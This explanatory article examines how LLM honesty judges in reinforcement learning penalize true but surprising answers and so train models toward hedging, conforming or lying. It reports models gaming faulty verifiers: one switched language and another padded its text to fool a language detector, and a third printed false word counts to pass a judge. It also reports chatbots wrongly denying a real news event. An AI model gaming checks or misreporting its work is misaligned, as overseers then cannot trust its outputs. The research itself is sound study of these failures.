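# Honesty judges that penalize true but surprising answers, and the hedging this teaches

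## How a judge of honesty can punish a true answer

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, something outside the model gives that output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use this method after first training the models to predict text. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

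A short program can score arithmetic by comparing the final answer with a key. This is seldom possible in medicine, science or open-ended writing, so developers often use a second language model, the judge, to score answers there. An honesty judge lowers the reward when it finds an answer false or deceptive, to train the policy not to invent facts or lie. But the judge's own knowledge has gaps and errors, so it occasionally flags a true statement, and training then makes the policy less likely to produce that statement.

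### The training loop

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty scoring and describe the loop behind most openly published reasoning models. The policy samples several answers to one question. A verifier, the general word in this literature for whatever does the scoring, gives each answer a 1 or a 0. An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

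$$A = \frac{r - m}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here r is the answer's reward, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A is the answer's advantage. The algorithm raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question the judge is wrong about. Three are true, but the judge flags them and they get a reward of 0. The other five say something else, pass, and get a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each true answer about −1.29. These advantages are the same whether the passing answers are false, vague, or empty. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

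If all eight answers had been true, the judge would have flagged all eight, every advantage would have been zero, and the question would not have changed the policy. So a wrongful flag changes the policy only when at least one sampled answer is not flagged, and it shifts the policy towards the unflagged answers.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes an experiment in which the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. One model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese. Another, OLMo, padded its answers with repetitive English words that caused the language-detection software to misidentify the language. Both models got past the verifier and kept improving at the task. By contrast, if a verifier rejects everything from one subject area, training on that area can only stall, since no answer there gets a higher reward than any other. Applying the English result to an honesty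 judge with a wrong belief requires an inference, because the fault in the experiment was artificial and concerned language, not facts. The inference is a small one, since the formula is the same and a judge that rejects one true claim usually leaves the model plenty of other things to say.

### Accuracy, honesty and what the judge can see

A claim is accurate if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds a test on this distinction. Under its definitions, a model lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the listener to accept the statement. It is inaccurate when its belief is false. A model that gives an outdated population figure in good faith is therefore inaccurate but honest. If a model knows the right figure and inflates it for a press release, it is lying even though its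 belief is accurate.

Ren and colleagues define a language model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. They ask each question three times neutrally, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and record "no belief" if the answers disagree. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement and compare what it says with its belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). They argue that many published tests of honesty actually measure accuracy.

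A judge inside a training loop typically sees one answer and rarely gets five extra questions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where nobody can tell what a system takes to be true. The judge still has to return a verdict, so it usually uses the facts in place of the policy's unknown belief. An answer that contradicts facts the policy ought to know then looks like a lie.

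Sometimes the developer supplies those facts. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge that audits customer-support conversations. The prompt lists the company's policy and what the customer is owed, and the judge must check the agent's statements against them. The judge's prompt in *TruthRL* (2025) includes a reference answer and an instruction to treat it as always correct. Such a judge can be no more accurate than the facts it is given, but the developer can inspect and correct those facts.

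A judge of honesty should compare the policy's statement with the policy's belief. Without a reference, the judge has only what it learned in training, so it compares the statement with its own belief and counts disagreement as dishonesty.

Giving a judge a reference answer does not reliably stop it from grading by its own view. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave thirteen judges questions whose correct reference answers they had swapped for wrong ones, and asked for grades according to the reference. On a set of science questions with randomly swapped references, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The weaker judges often rejected answers that matched the reference. Because these references were false, such a judge was right about the facts but failed to follow its instructions.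 When the reference is true and newer than the judge's knowledge, the same behavior penalizes correct answers.

A judge of honesty can still be useful. OpenAI has trained models to follow an answer with a "confession", a second output that reports where the answer fell short and is rewarded only for honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the judge of these confessions needs no correct answers to compare with. In one of their experiments, a model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths for a judge that counted words badly. The model learned to print the required number after each sentence, whatever the true count, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. But the same judge became steadily better at assessing the confessions, ending near 100% accuracy. Admitting a failure is easy, and the judge can easily check a confession that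 points to the faulty sentence.

Their argument that honesty earns the most reward depends on the honest report passing the judge more often than a dishonest one does. A confession about a miscounted sentence meets this condition because the judge can check the sentence in the transcript. A claim about the outside world may not meet it, especially if the claim is true but the judge has good reason to think it false.

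### Four outcomes and two vocabularies

An honesty judge can flag or pass an answer, and either decision can be right or wrong. The flag is the positive result, as with a smoke alarm, so flagging an honest answer is a false positive. Most research on verifiers treats acceptance as the positive result because the verifier looks for correct answers, so rejecting a correct answer is a false negative.

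| The policy's answer | The judge | Name when a flag is positive | Name in most work on verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and sincere | accepts | true negative | true positive |
| True and sincere | flags | **false positive** | false negative |
| False or deceptive | flags | true positive | true negative |
| False or deceptive | accepts | false negative | false positive |

The relevant error is the false positive in the second row, where the judge flags a true, sincerely stated claim. Other papers may use a different name for it. *TinyV* (2025), for instance, reports that 38.5% of some 226,000 answers rejected by one mathematical verifier were correct, and calls them false negatives. The figure shows how common wrongful rejection can be, but that verifier failed to recognize correct answers mainly because of differences in language, format and notation. An honesty judge can understand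 an answer and still reject it because the answer contradicts what the judge learned.

### A running example: the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, an infinite sum closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that every zero of the function, apart from one well-understood family, has a real part of exactly ½. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

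*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, provided the certificate a day later. The certificate rests on four checks. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library is exactly the vetted statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend.

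Suppose that in December 2026 somebody asks a policy with web search whether anyone has proved the Riemann hypothesis. The policy finds these pages, and its answer goes to an honesty judge that has no search and whose training data ended that summer. The judge's state of knowledge is easy to reconstruct. In *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, published in *Scientific American* on August 12, 2026, Howlett wrote that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". This was fair, because Claude had quickly given up on the hypothesis and had instead shown that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie where Riemann expected them, up from 41.6%. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard saw no way to get from that result to a full proof.

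There was also a long record of false claims to have settled the hypothesis. A web page titled *Proposed (dis)proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis* collects them, including the "simple proof" that the eminent mathematician Michael Atiyah presented in Heidelberg in 2018, to mostly sceptical reactions. A judge that learned from such material will give the policy's claim a very low prior, which is the probability it assigns before weighing the answer. The claim is then a surprising truth, meaning that it is true but the judge finds it improbable. The popular falsehood is the answer the judge expects, that the hypothesis is still open. Outdated knowledge is only one reason a judge might find a true claim improbable.

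The policy has roughly five replies open to it:

- It can assert the truth: "Yes, Levent Alpöge published a proof in November 2026."
- It can hedge: "There have been recent claims of a proof, but the matter is still under discussion."
- It can abstain: "I don't know whether anyone has proved it."
- It can conform: "No, it remains one of the great open problems of mathematics."
- It can assert the truth with evidence, adding links to the Lean communities' statement and to Rubinstein's checks and a line on what each of them tested.

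If the judge goes by its own view of the facts, it flags the plain assertion and accepts the conforming reply. For a policy that has just read the certificate, the conforming reply meets Ren and colleagues' definition of a lie, since it contradicts what the policy believes and is meant to be accepted by the listener, so the honesty reward would reinforce lying. The hedge probably passes too, since nothing in it contradicts what the judge expects. Whether the last reply passes depends on whether the judge reads the evidence and lets it outweigh the prior. Which of the five replies earns the most reward depends on the size of the penalty and how often each reply passes.

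### Calibrated uncertainty and epistemic cowardice

Hedging is harder to classify than lying because it is often the right response. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, and the company uses it in training. The document treats honesty as much more than avoiding false statements. It defines epistemic cowardice as "giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people", and counts it as a violation of honesty.

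They also call for calibration, meaning that the model should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, even when evidence and sound reasoning put it at odds with official scientific bodies. Hedging is therefore a fault only when it conveys less confidence than the model has.

The Riemann case is a good test of the distinction because it has true caveats. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, the institute calls the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but it also expects an arduous journey to rigorous human understanding and defends its unhurried pace in evaluating solutions. Rubinstein is writing a guide in the style of classical number theory. The November 22 draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not itself prove.

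A calibrated reply can say that the hypothesis has a proof, that computers have checked every step, that mathematicians are still working out an account people can follow, and that the prize process lies ahead. Each caveat is about something specific, and none casts doubt on the theorem. The reply about "recent claims" and a matter "under discussion" draws on the same facts but leaves the reader thinking that the proof might be wrong. Counting qualifiers would not distinguish the two replies, since the calibrated one may well contain more.

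Abstention can likewise be honest or dishonest. Askell and Carlsmith give the model a weak duty to volunteer information and a stronger duty not to deceive, so a model may keep its opinion to itself and remain honest. But if a policy has just read the certificate and answers "I don't know", it makes a false statement about its own knowledge. The same rules exempt what they call performative assertions, which both sides understand are not expressions of the speaker's own view. A model therefore doesn't lie when it writes a persuasive essay, at a user's request, arguing that the hypothesis is still open.

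The word "deliberately" in the definition fits reinforcement learning badly. Training makes accepted wordings more likely, so a policy could become vague about the Riemann proof without any intention to placate anyone. An auditor can check the gap between the policy's wording and its belief. Neutral questions of the kind Ren and colleagues use can establish the belief, but their headline honesty score does not measure the gap. The score is one minus the share of lies, and they record evasive answers separately from lies, so a policy that had learned to go vague under pressure would not score lower.

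## Why judges take surprising truths for falsehoods

A judge can flag a true claim without reasoning badly. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this easy to see. Suppose the judge gives a claim a prior of 2%, and its only further evidence is that the policy asserts the claim. The judge estimates that the policy asserts claims of this kind 90% of the time when they are true and 10% of the time when they are false. The probability that the claim is true, given that the policy asserts it, is then

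$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{asserted}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.018}{0.116} \approx 0.155$$

The policy's assertion has raised the probability that the claim is true from 2% to about 15.5%, but the claim is still probably false. A judge that flags any claim it considers less than 50% likely to be true will flag this one.

### When flagging a truth is sound reasoning

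If the judge's estimates are right, 200 of every 10,000 claims like this are true, and the policy asserts 180 of them. It also asserts 980 of the 9,800 false ones. The judge flags all 1,160 assertions, 980 of them correctly. It could avoid the 180 false positives only by also letting the 980 false claims through, because it has no information that distinguishes them.

The calculation depends on two estimates, and an error in either can mislead the judge. Suppose the policy has web search and asserts only 1% of the false claims. It then makes 98 false assertions and 180 true ones, so about 65% of its assertions are true. A judge that still assumes the policy asserts 10% of the false claims will flag all 278 assertions, and most of those flags will be mistakes. This error is systematic because it recurs whenever the policy has evidence that the judge underrates. In the Riemann example, the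 policy had read the certificate, but the judge treated its answer like any other chatbot's remark about a famous open problem.

The judge's prior can also be wrong. If the judge gives each of a set of claims a 2% chance of being true, but 10% of them are true, then the policy's assertion of such a claim should raise its probability to 50%, and the judge will be wrong about half the time when it flags one as false.

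The ratio of the two assertion rates measures the strength of the evidence. In the first example the ratio is 90 to 10, or 9, but a claim with a 2% prior needs a ratio of 49 to reach even odds. A language model doesn't normally work through this formula before it gives a verdict, but the formula provides a standard for checking the verdict. It also separates two possible errors, since the model may set the prior too low or give the evidence too little weight.

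### Misconceptions in the training text

Language models are trained on text that people wrote, so they also learn people's false beliefs. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is highly probable given the model's training text. Larger models learn their training text better, including its misconceptions. They should therefore make fewer mistakes in multiplication, but *TruthfulQA* predicted that they would produce more imitative falsehoods, a pattern it called inverse scaling.

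The prediction dates from the time of GPT-3, a model that did little more than continue text. Developers now train their models much further after that stage, and the web is full of corrections of the best-known misconceptions, so a current judge probably knows those corrections. Misconceptions that few people have corrected in writing are the bigger worry, and they are also the hardest to collect for a test. Even a list that experts compile for this purpose can contain errors. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for invented facts, warns that some of the answers *TruthfulQA* counts as correct are wrong or out of date, so a judge that graded by them would penalize some true answers.

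A judge's misconception leads it to flag a true answer only when the policy doesn't share the misconception, perhaps because the policy can search the web or has newer training data. The policy and judge often learned from much the same text, and if both absorbed the same error, the policy states the popular falsehood and the judge accepts it. A developer who keeps improving the policy but not the judge should therefore expect more wrongful flags over time.

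### Events after the training data ends

On January 3, 2026, United States forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, *Wired* asked several chatbots why this had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* includes long excerpts from *Wired*'s report. The free default version of ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the question's premise. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

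ChatGPT erred on the first morning partly because that version's training data ended in September 2024, and partly because it did not search the web. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism put the same question to it two days later, and it searched the web and answered correctly, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

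Although these chatbots were answering a reader, not grading another model, ChatGPT's reply has the form of a verdict and includes a theory of why somebody would make the supposedly false claim. An honesty judge without a search tool has the same problem with every question about recent events. If it reasons this way, it will treat an accurate news report as misinformation.

The remedy seems to be for the judge to account for its knowledge cutoff. If the training data contain no report of an event, that is strong evidence against it only if the data cover the time when it would have happened. Models have not been good at this. *CANDY* (2025), a benchmark for checking Chinese misinformation, gave each model 200 items that depended on the date, and the models contradicted the facts in 75% of cases. On average, they acknowledged their knowledge cutoff in less than 30% of cases, although Yi-large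 did so in over 95%.

A developer can also give the judge the missing evidence. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested how much this helps. They collected 3,995 true claims from Wikipedia's current events portal, all about events later than the training data of the seven models in the study. They kept only claims that the models judged wrongly without evidence, so every claim was a surprising truth or close to one. Then they gave the models correct evidence and asked again.

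A low error rate in this test could just mean that a model accepts whatever evidence it is given. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a second test on claims from fact-checking sites, using evidence they had altered to support the wrong verdict. The last column below gives the share of cases in which a model kept its verdict after seeing the altered evidence, counting only cases where it had previously given the correct verdict every time.

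| Model | Still wrong about recent events after reading correct evidence | Kept a confident, correct verdict after reading misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 2.7% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 42.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.0% | 40.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.7% | 71.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 73.6% | 56.3% |
| Phi-4 | 75.5% | 49.4% |

Llama3-8B accepted nearly every true report, but it also abandoned most of its correct verdicts when the evidence was false. Gemini-2.5-flash still rejected almost three quarters of the true claims even when given the proof. Phi-4 did badly on both tests. These are all older models, and a larger one, Llama3-70B, balanced its prior against the evidence much better than the smaller Llama models, so these rates are weak evidence of how a judge in late 2026 would perform. The variation between models matters more, because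 a developer who gives a judge a search tool doesn't know what the judge will do with the results until somebody has tested that judge.

Judges that collect the evidence themselves can make the same mistake. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that inspected the same database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One of them had first read a false verdict attributed to an expert who had screened the run. That judge failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. The misleading prior came from the prompt rather than from training, but the judge still followed it over the decisive evidence it had confirmed.

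### Arguments with unbelievable conclusions

When a policy supports a surprising claim with an argument, the judge has to check whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. People tend to confuse whether a conclusion follows with whether they believe it, which is known as belief bias.

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) looked for the same tendency in language models. They built 1,280 syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and asked only whether the conclusion followed. One was: all canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats. The first premise and the conclusion are absurd, but the logic is valid.

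When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it recognized 100% of the valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false conclusions. It also accepted as valid about a third of the invalid arguments with true conclusions. Writing out its reasoning first removed most of the bias, and it then recognized 93% of the valid arguments with false conclusions.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer. They found one direction in these numbers that separated arguments the model called valid from those it called invalid, and another that separated statements it called true from those it called false. The two directions were much more alike than chance or the shared yes-or-no format would explain. Adding the "true" direction to the model's activity while it judged an argument could make it change its verdict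 from invalid to valid. Across models, the closer the two directions were, the stronger the belief bias.

In terms of Bayes' rule, a judge with this bias counts its prior twice. Take again the claim with a 2% prior, and suppose the policy's argument warrants a likelihood ratio of 100. That should raise the claim's probability to 67%. If the judge lowers the ratio to 20 because the conclusion seems implausible, the probability reaches only 29%, and the judge flags the claim. Since a valid argument can reach a false conclusion only from a false premise, an implausible conclusion is a good reason to recheck the premises, but not to find fault with the logic.

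The conclusions in this experiment were false, but the result should also hold for surprising truths, because both look false to the judge. This matters for debate and every other scheme in which the policy tries to argue a judge out of a mistaken belief. A judge that reasons before giving a verdict should have much less of this bias, at least when the argument is short enough to check line by line.

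### Memorized answers to altered questions

A judge may also know the right answer to a slightly different question. One example is the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses one of three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the others. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other two doors to show a goat, then offers a switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three, but most people first think the odds are even. *Modeling the Monty Hall Decision Problem with Reaction Kinetics* (2025) recounts that the mathematician Paul Erdős reportedly refused to accept the advantage of switching until he saw a computer simulation.

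Now suppose the host doesn't know where the car is, opens one of the two other doors at random, and happens to reveal a goat. The contestant has chosen door 1, and the host opens door 3. The table gives the probability of seeing a goat behind door 3 for each place the car might be.

| Car is behind | Prior | Host knows and avoids the car | Host opens a door at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 (chosen) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
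| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

In the original game, the probability that the car is behind door 2 is

$$\frac{\frac13 \times 1}{\frac13 \times \frac12 + \frac13 \times 1} = \frac23$$

and with the random host it is

$$\frac{\frac13 \times \frac12}{\frac13 \times \frac12 + \frac13 \times \frac12} = \frac12$$

Counting games gives the same result. In 300 games with a random host, the contestant first picks the car in about 100, and the host then reveals a goat whichever door he opens. In the other 200, he reveals the car about half the time, and those 100 games don't count because, in the question, he revealed a goat. Of the 200 games left, staying wins 100 and switching wins 100. *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets* (2008), which writes the puzzle as a logic program, also finds no gain from switching when the host can open the door with the car.

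A policy that reads the question carefully answers 1/2. A judge that has memorized the famous 2/3, which is correct for the better-known original puzzle but wrong here, will flag this answer. It will be unusually confident because 1/2 is the well-known wrong answer to the original.

Several studies have found models relying on familiar answers when they solve puzzles. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) took 25 classic puzzles and wrote 149 similar-looking variants with different answers. The leading models were close to perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often reproducing a stock solution that no longer fitted. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models solved 84.9% of genuine riddles but only 50.7% of altered versions that called for a literal answer. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original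 and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

The Monty Hall variant has been in textbooks and papers for years, so a strong judge may well get it right. The risk of error is greater with alterations nobody has written about, such as an exam question with one changed condition or a medical case that departs from the standard presentation in a single finding. Both studies tested models on solving problems, whereas a judge only has to recognize a good solution. Whether that is easier depends on how the judge grades.

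### Judges that overrule the answer key

Lee and colleagues ran a swapped-reference experiment to test whether a judge uses the answer key it is given. They drew up to 1,000 questions from each of four datasets: NaturalQuestions-Open and PopQA, which ask mostly about general knowledge; SciQ, which covers school science; and FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. Each question had two reference answers, the original and a false replacement, and two candidate answers, one matching each reference, which made four pairings. The judge was supposed to accept a candidate that matched the reference it was given and reject one that didn't, even when the reference was false.

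There were two main kinds of false reference. A random swap replaced the correct answer with the answer to another question of the same general type. For example, the answer key gave the number of University of California campuses as 126 instead of 10. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that sounded reasonable, such as that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. Lee and colleagues kept a plausible swap only if none of the thirteen judges believed it.

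Every judge was less accurate on random swaps. On SciQ, GPT-4o lost about half its accuracy, while GPT-5 lost very little. Plausible swaps reduced accuracy less, and GPT-4o still scored 77.1% on SciQ with them.

GPT-4o's accuracy of about 50% with random swaps came from rejecting most answers, not from guessing. With a swapped reference, it accepted only 14.0% of the answers that matched the reference and correctly rejected 85.5% of those that didn't, which were the true ones. An answer apparently had to agree with both the reference and the model's own knowledge, and no answer could do both. On the same questions, a small reasoning model, Qwen-3-4B-think, made the opposite error. It accepted 92.7% of the answers that matched the false reference and 76% of the true answers that contradicted it, as though agreement with either standard were enough. Both models score poorly, but only GPT-4o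 would penalize a policy for repeating a false reference that conflicts with the judge's own knowledge.

Size alone didn't help, since some larger models in the Qwen family departed from the answer key more than smaller ones did. Training a model to reason at length seems to have helped a good deal. On SciQ with random swaps, Qwen-3-30B scored 49.3% and its reasoning version scored 85.2%.

Asking an ordinary model to reason can make the problem worse. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference narrowed GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but a request to reason step by step widened the drop to 66.2. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which the added reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in every case the model appealed to what it knew about the world. In one, the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge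 noted that the reference was wrong, that the candidate repeated the error and that the answer should have been Shere Khan, and it marked the candidate incorrect. Written reasoning helped in the syllogism experiment because it made the model check the form of the argument, but here it gave the model a chance to recall the fact it was supposed to set aside.

Lee and colleagues ran a control to rule out the possibility that odd references had simply confused the judges. They picked questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and made the judge's answer the new reference. The gap between the two references almost disappeared. The judges could evidently follow a changed reference when it matched their own answer, so the earlier failures came from the conflict between the references and the judges' knowledge.

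On these questions the judge had disagreed with the original reference, but in the control it graded about as accurately with that reference as with its own answer. It may have had little confidence in its own answers, or it may have recognized the better answer when shown it. Either way, a judge that resists an absurd falsehood may still accept a correction.

The strength of the judge's prior seems to matter most. Judges were less likely to follow references that named very famous people than references that named obscure ones. On FreshQA, they departed from the answer key most often on facts that never change, and seldom on facts that change quickly. This should help with news, because a judge whose prior allows for a change of officeholder may accept a reference that names a new one. The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case, because it went unproved for 167 years and its unproved status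 looked as permanent as any other fact in the judge's training text.

The experiment shows that a judge's strong prior knowledge can override an explicit standard. Because the swapped references were false, these accuracies don't estimate how often a judge wrongly penalizes a truthful policy. To estimate that rate, an auditor needs true claims to which the judge assigns low probability.

### A judge grades best what it can answer

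A study with real questions and correct reference answers comes closer to that situation. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, with reference answers. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, MT-Bench. Fifteen of the 40 answers supplied with the benchmark questions turned out to be wrong or badly reasoned. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded every answer. The researchers set aside the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

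A judge then saw pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, and had to pick the correct one. It saw each pair in both orders, and if its two choices differed, the result counted as a tie. Krumdick and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with the experts using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts had also graded the judge's own answers to the questions, so the researchers were able to separate the questions it could answer correctly from those it could not. GPT-4o's agreement was as follows:

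| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

When GPT-4o graded with its own answer as the reference, it agreed closely with the experts on questions it could answer correctly and hardly at all on the others. Comparison with the first row suggests why it is risky to have a judge solve the problem before it grades. GPT-4o's own answer helped on the questions it could answer, but on the others it graded somewhat worse than with no reference, presumably because it now had a definite wrong answer to compare with.

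In the last row, GPT-4o reached 0.83 on the same questions it had got wrong, once it was given an expert's answer to each. It could compare two answers but had lacked the correct one, which is evidence against these questions just being harder to grade. The result also qualifies the swapped-reference study, because GPT-4o mostly followed the reference when the reference was true and GPT-4o had no answer or a wrong one. A much smaller model with expert references could even grade better than GPT-4o without them.

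The study doesn't isolate surprising truths. A judge can get a question wrong because it doesn't know the answer, makes an arithmetic error, or is sure of something false, and κ doesn't distinguish these causes. But the puzzle results now look more relevant to judges. If a judge grades well mainly on problems it can solve itself, a question that misleads it when solving is likely to mislead it when grading too.

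A reference answer doesn't always help a judge. Krumdick and colleagues also gave judges deliberately wrong references, and the judges then rejected many correct answers, although occasionally one correctly overruled the reference. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable. On one such set of questions, it raised a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its success on correct and on false answers, from 0.645 to 0.919. On sentences that summarize an article, where many wordings are acceptable, a judge given a reference summary instead of the article did no better than a judge given neither, and it marked correct sentences as false. "Has anyone proved the Riemann hypothesis?" has only one acceptable answer, but a request to explain what the proof means for number theory has many. If a judge had a single model essay for that request,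 it might treat any true statement missing from the essay as made up.

A developer who chooses a judge by its score on a bias benchmark may learn nothing about whether it mistakes surprising truths for falsehoods. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish biases, such as a preference for long or confident answers, from errors caused by missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. Their benchmark covers twelve biases and deliberately excludes these errors by counting only cases that the judge got right before the researchers added a distraction. This is a sensible way to study bias, but a judge could get a perfect score and still flag every true claim that contradicts what it learned in training.

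## Measuring false positives on surprising truths

Ordinary benchmarks contain few true claims that a given judge finds improbable, so an auditor has to build the test set.

### Building the test set

Each claim needs evidence that would settle the matter for a careful reader, such as a computer-checked proof or an official record. A language model's agreement doesn't count, because the model may make the same mistakes as the judge.

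The judge then rates the probability of each claim in a separate session, without seeing the policy's answer. The auditor can ask for a percentage several times and take the average. An auditor who can read the judge's token probabilities can measure this more directly. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) takes a model's own answer to a question and calculates how much less probable the model finds the claim than that answer. The paper applies this to the model being trained, but the calculation works equally well on a judge. It also gives the auditor the judge's own answer, which will often be the popular falsehood.

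Such a score detects disagreement rather than error. In the experiment, it separated lies about well-known facts from new truths fairly well, but it hardly separated those lies from legitimate updates to similar facts (0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). Each claim therefore has to be checked against evidence from outside the judge.

The auditor sorts the claims into bands chosen in advance, for example below 5%, 5–20%, 20–50% and above 50%, and matches each surprising truth with an unsurprising truth and a popular falsehood. For example, the auditor could match "Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis" with the unsurprising truth that Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the popular falsehood that the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

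Comparing each surprising truth with an unsurprising one of equal difficulty keeps an auditor from mistaking a judge's trouble with hard questions for a reaction to surprise. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that verifiers reject more correct answers as problems get harder, and Gupta and Joshi give its figures as 49.0% in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest. Human ratings are a safer measure of difficulty than model failure rates, because a question that most models fail may be one on which they share a misconception.

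*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) shows why judges' scores need to be compared with human scores. Its judges scored whether sentences matched the data supplied with them and, in a separate run, labelled the sentences they considered contrary to fact. One judge, Kimi, scored those sentences 0.328 points lower, but human scores fell by 0.567 points, so the sentences really were worse and Kimi was lenient. Without the human scores, Kimi's lower scores would look like a penalty for disbelief. The judges' task was to compare sentences with data, so the result doesn't rule out such a penalty in judges that decide what is true.

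Comparing the judge's flag rates on surprising truths and the matching popular falsehoods shows which it penalizes more. If it flags 40% of both, it isn't separating truth from falsehood on these topics. If it flags 40% of the truths and 3% of the falsehoods, the policy will usually get more reward for stating the falsehood.

### Running the judge as it runs in training

The auditor should give the judge the same prompt, tools, reference material and threshold as in training, because each can change the error rate. In one experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

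The threshold can matter even more. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used judges that gave each short factual answer a probability of being correct. With the usual threshold of 0.5, a judge based on Qwen rejected 13% of the correct answers from a Llama model. It also accepted about half of the wrong ones, so they raised the threshold to 0.98. The judge then rejected 56% of the correct answers, including some to which it had given high probabilities, such as "Rome" (0.96) for the capital of the Roman Republic.

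Some of these rejections were unavoidable. If a share ρ of the answers is correct and the judge accepts a share A of all answers, it must reject at least

$$1 - \frac{A}{\rho}$$

of the correct ones, however much it knows. Here 83% of the answers were correct and the judge accepted 37%, so it had to reject about 55% of the correct ones. Its actual rate of 56% makes it look like an excellent judge that somebody had set very strictly. A breakdown by topic gives a different picture. At this level of strictness, four judges accepted 54–92% of the correct answers about capitals of present-day states but only 13–45% of those about former states such as Yugoslavia.

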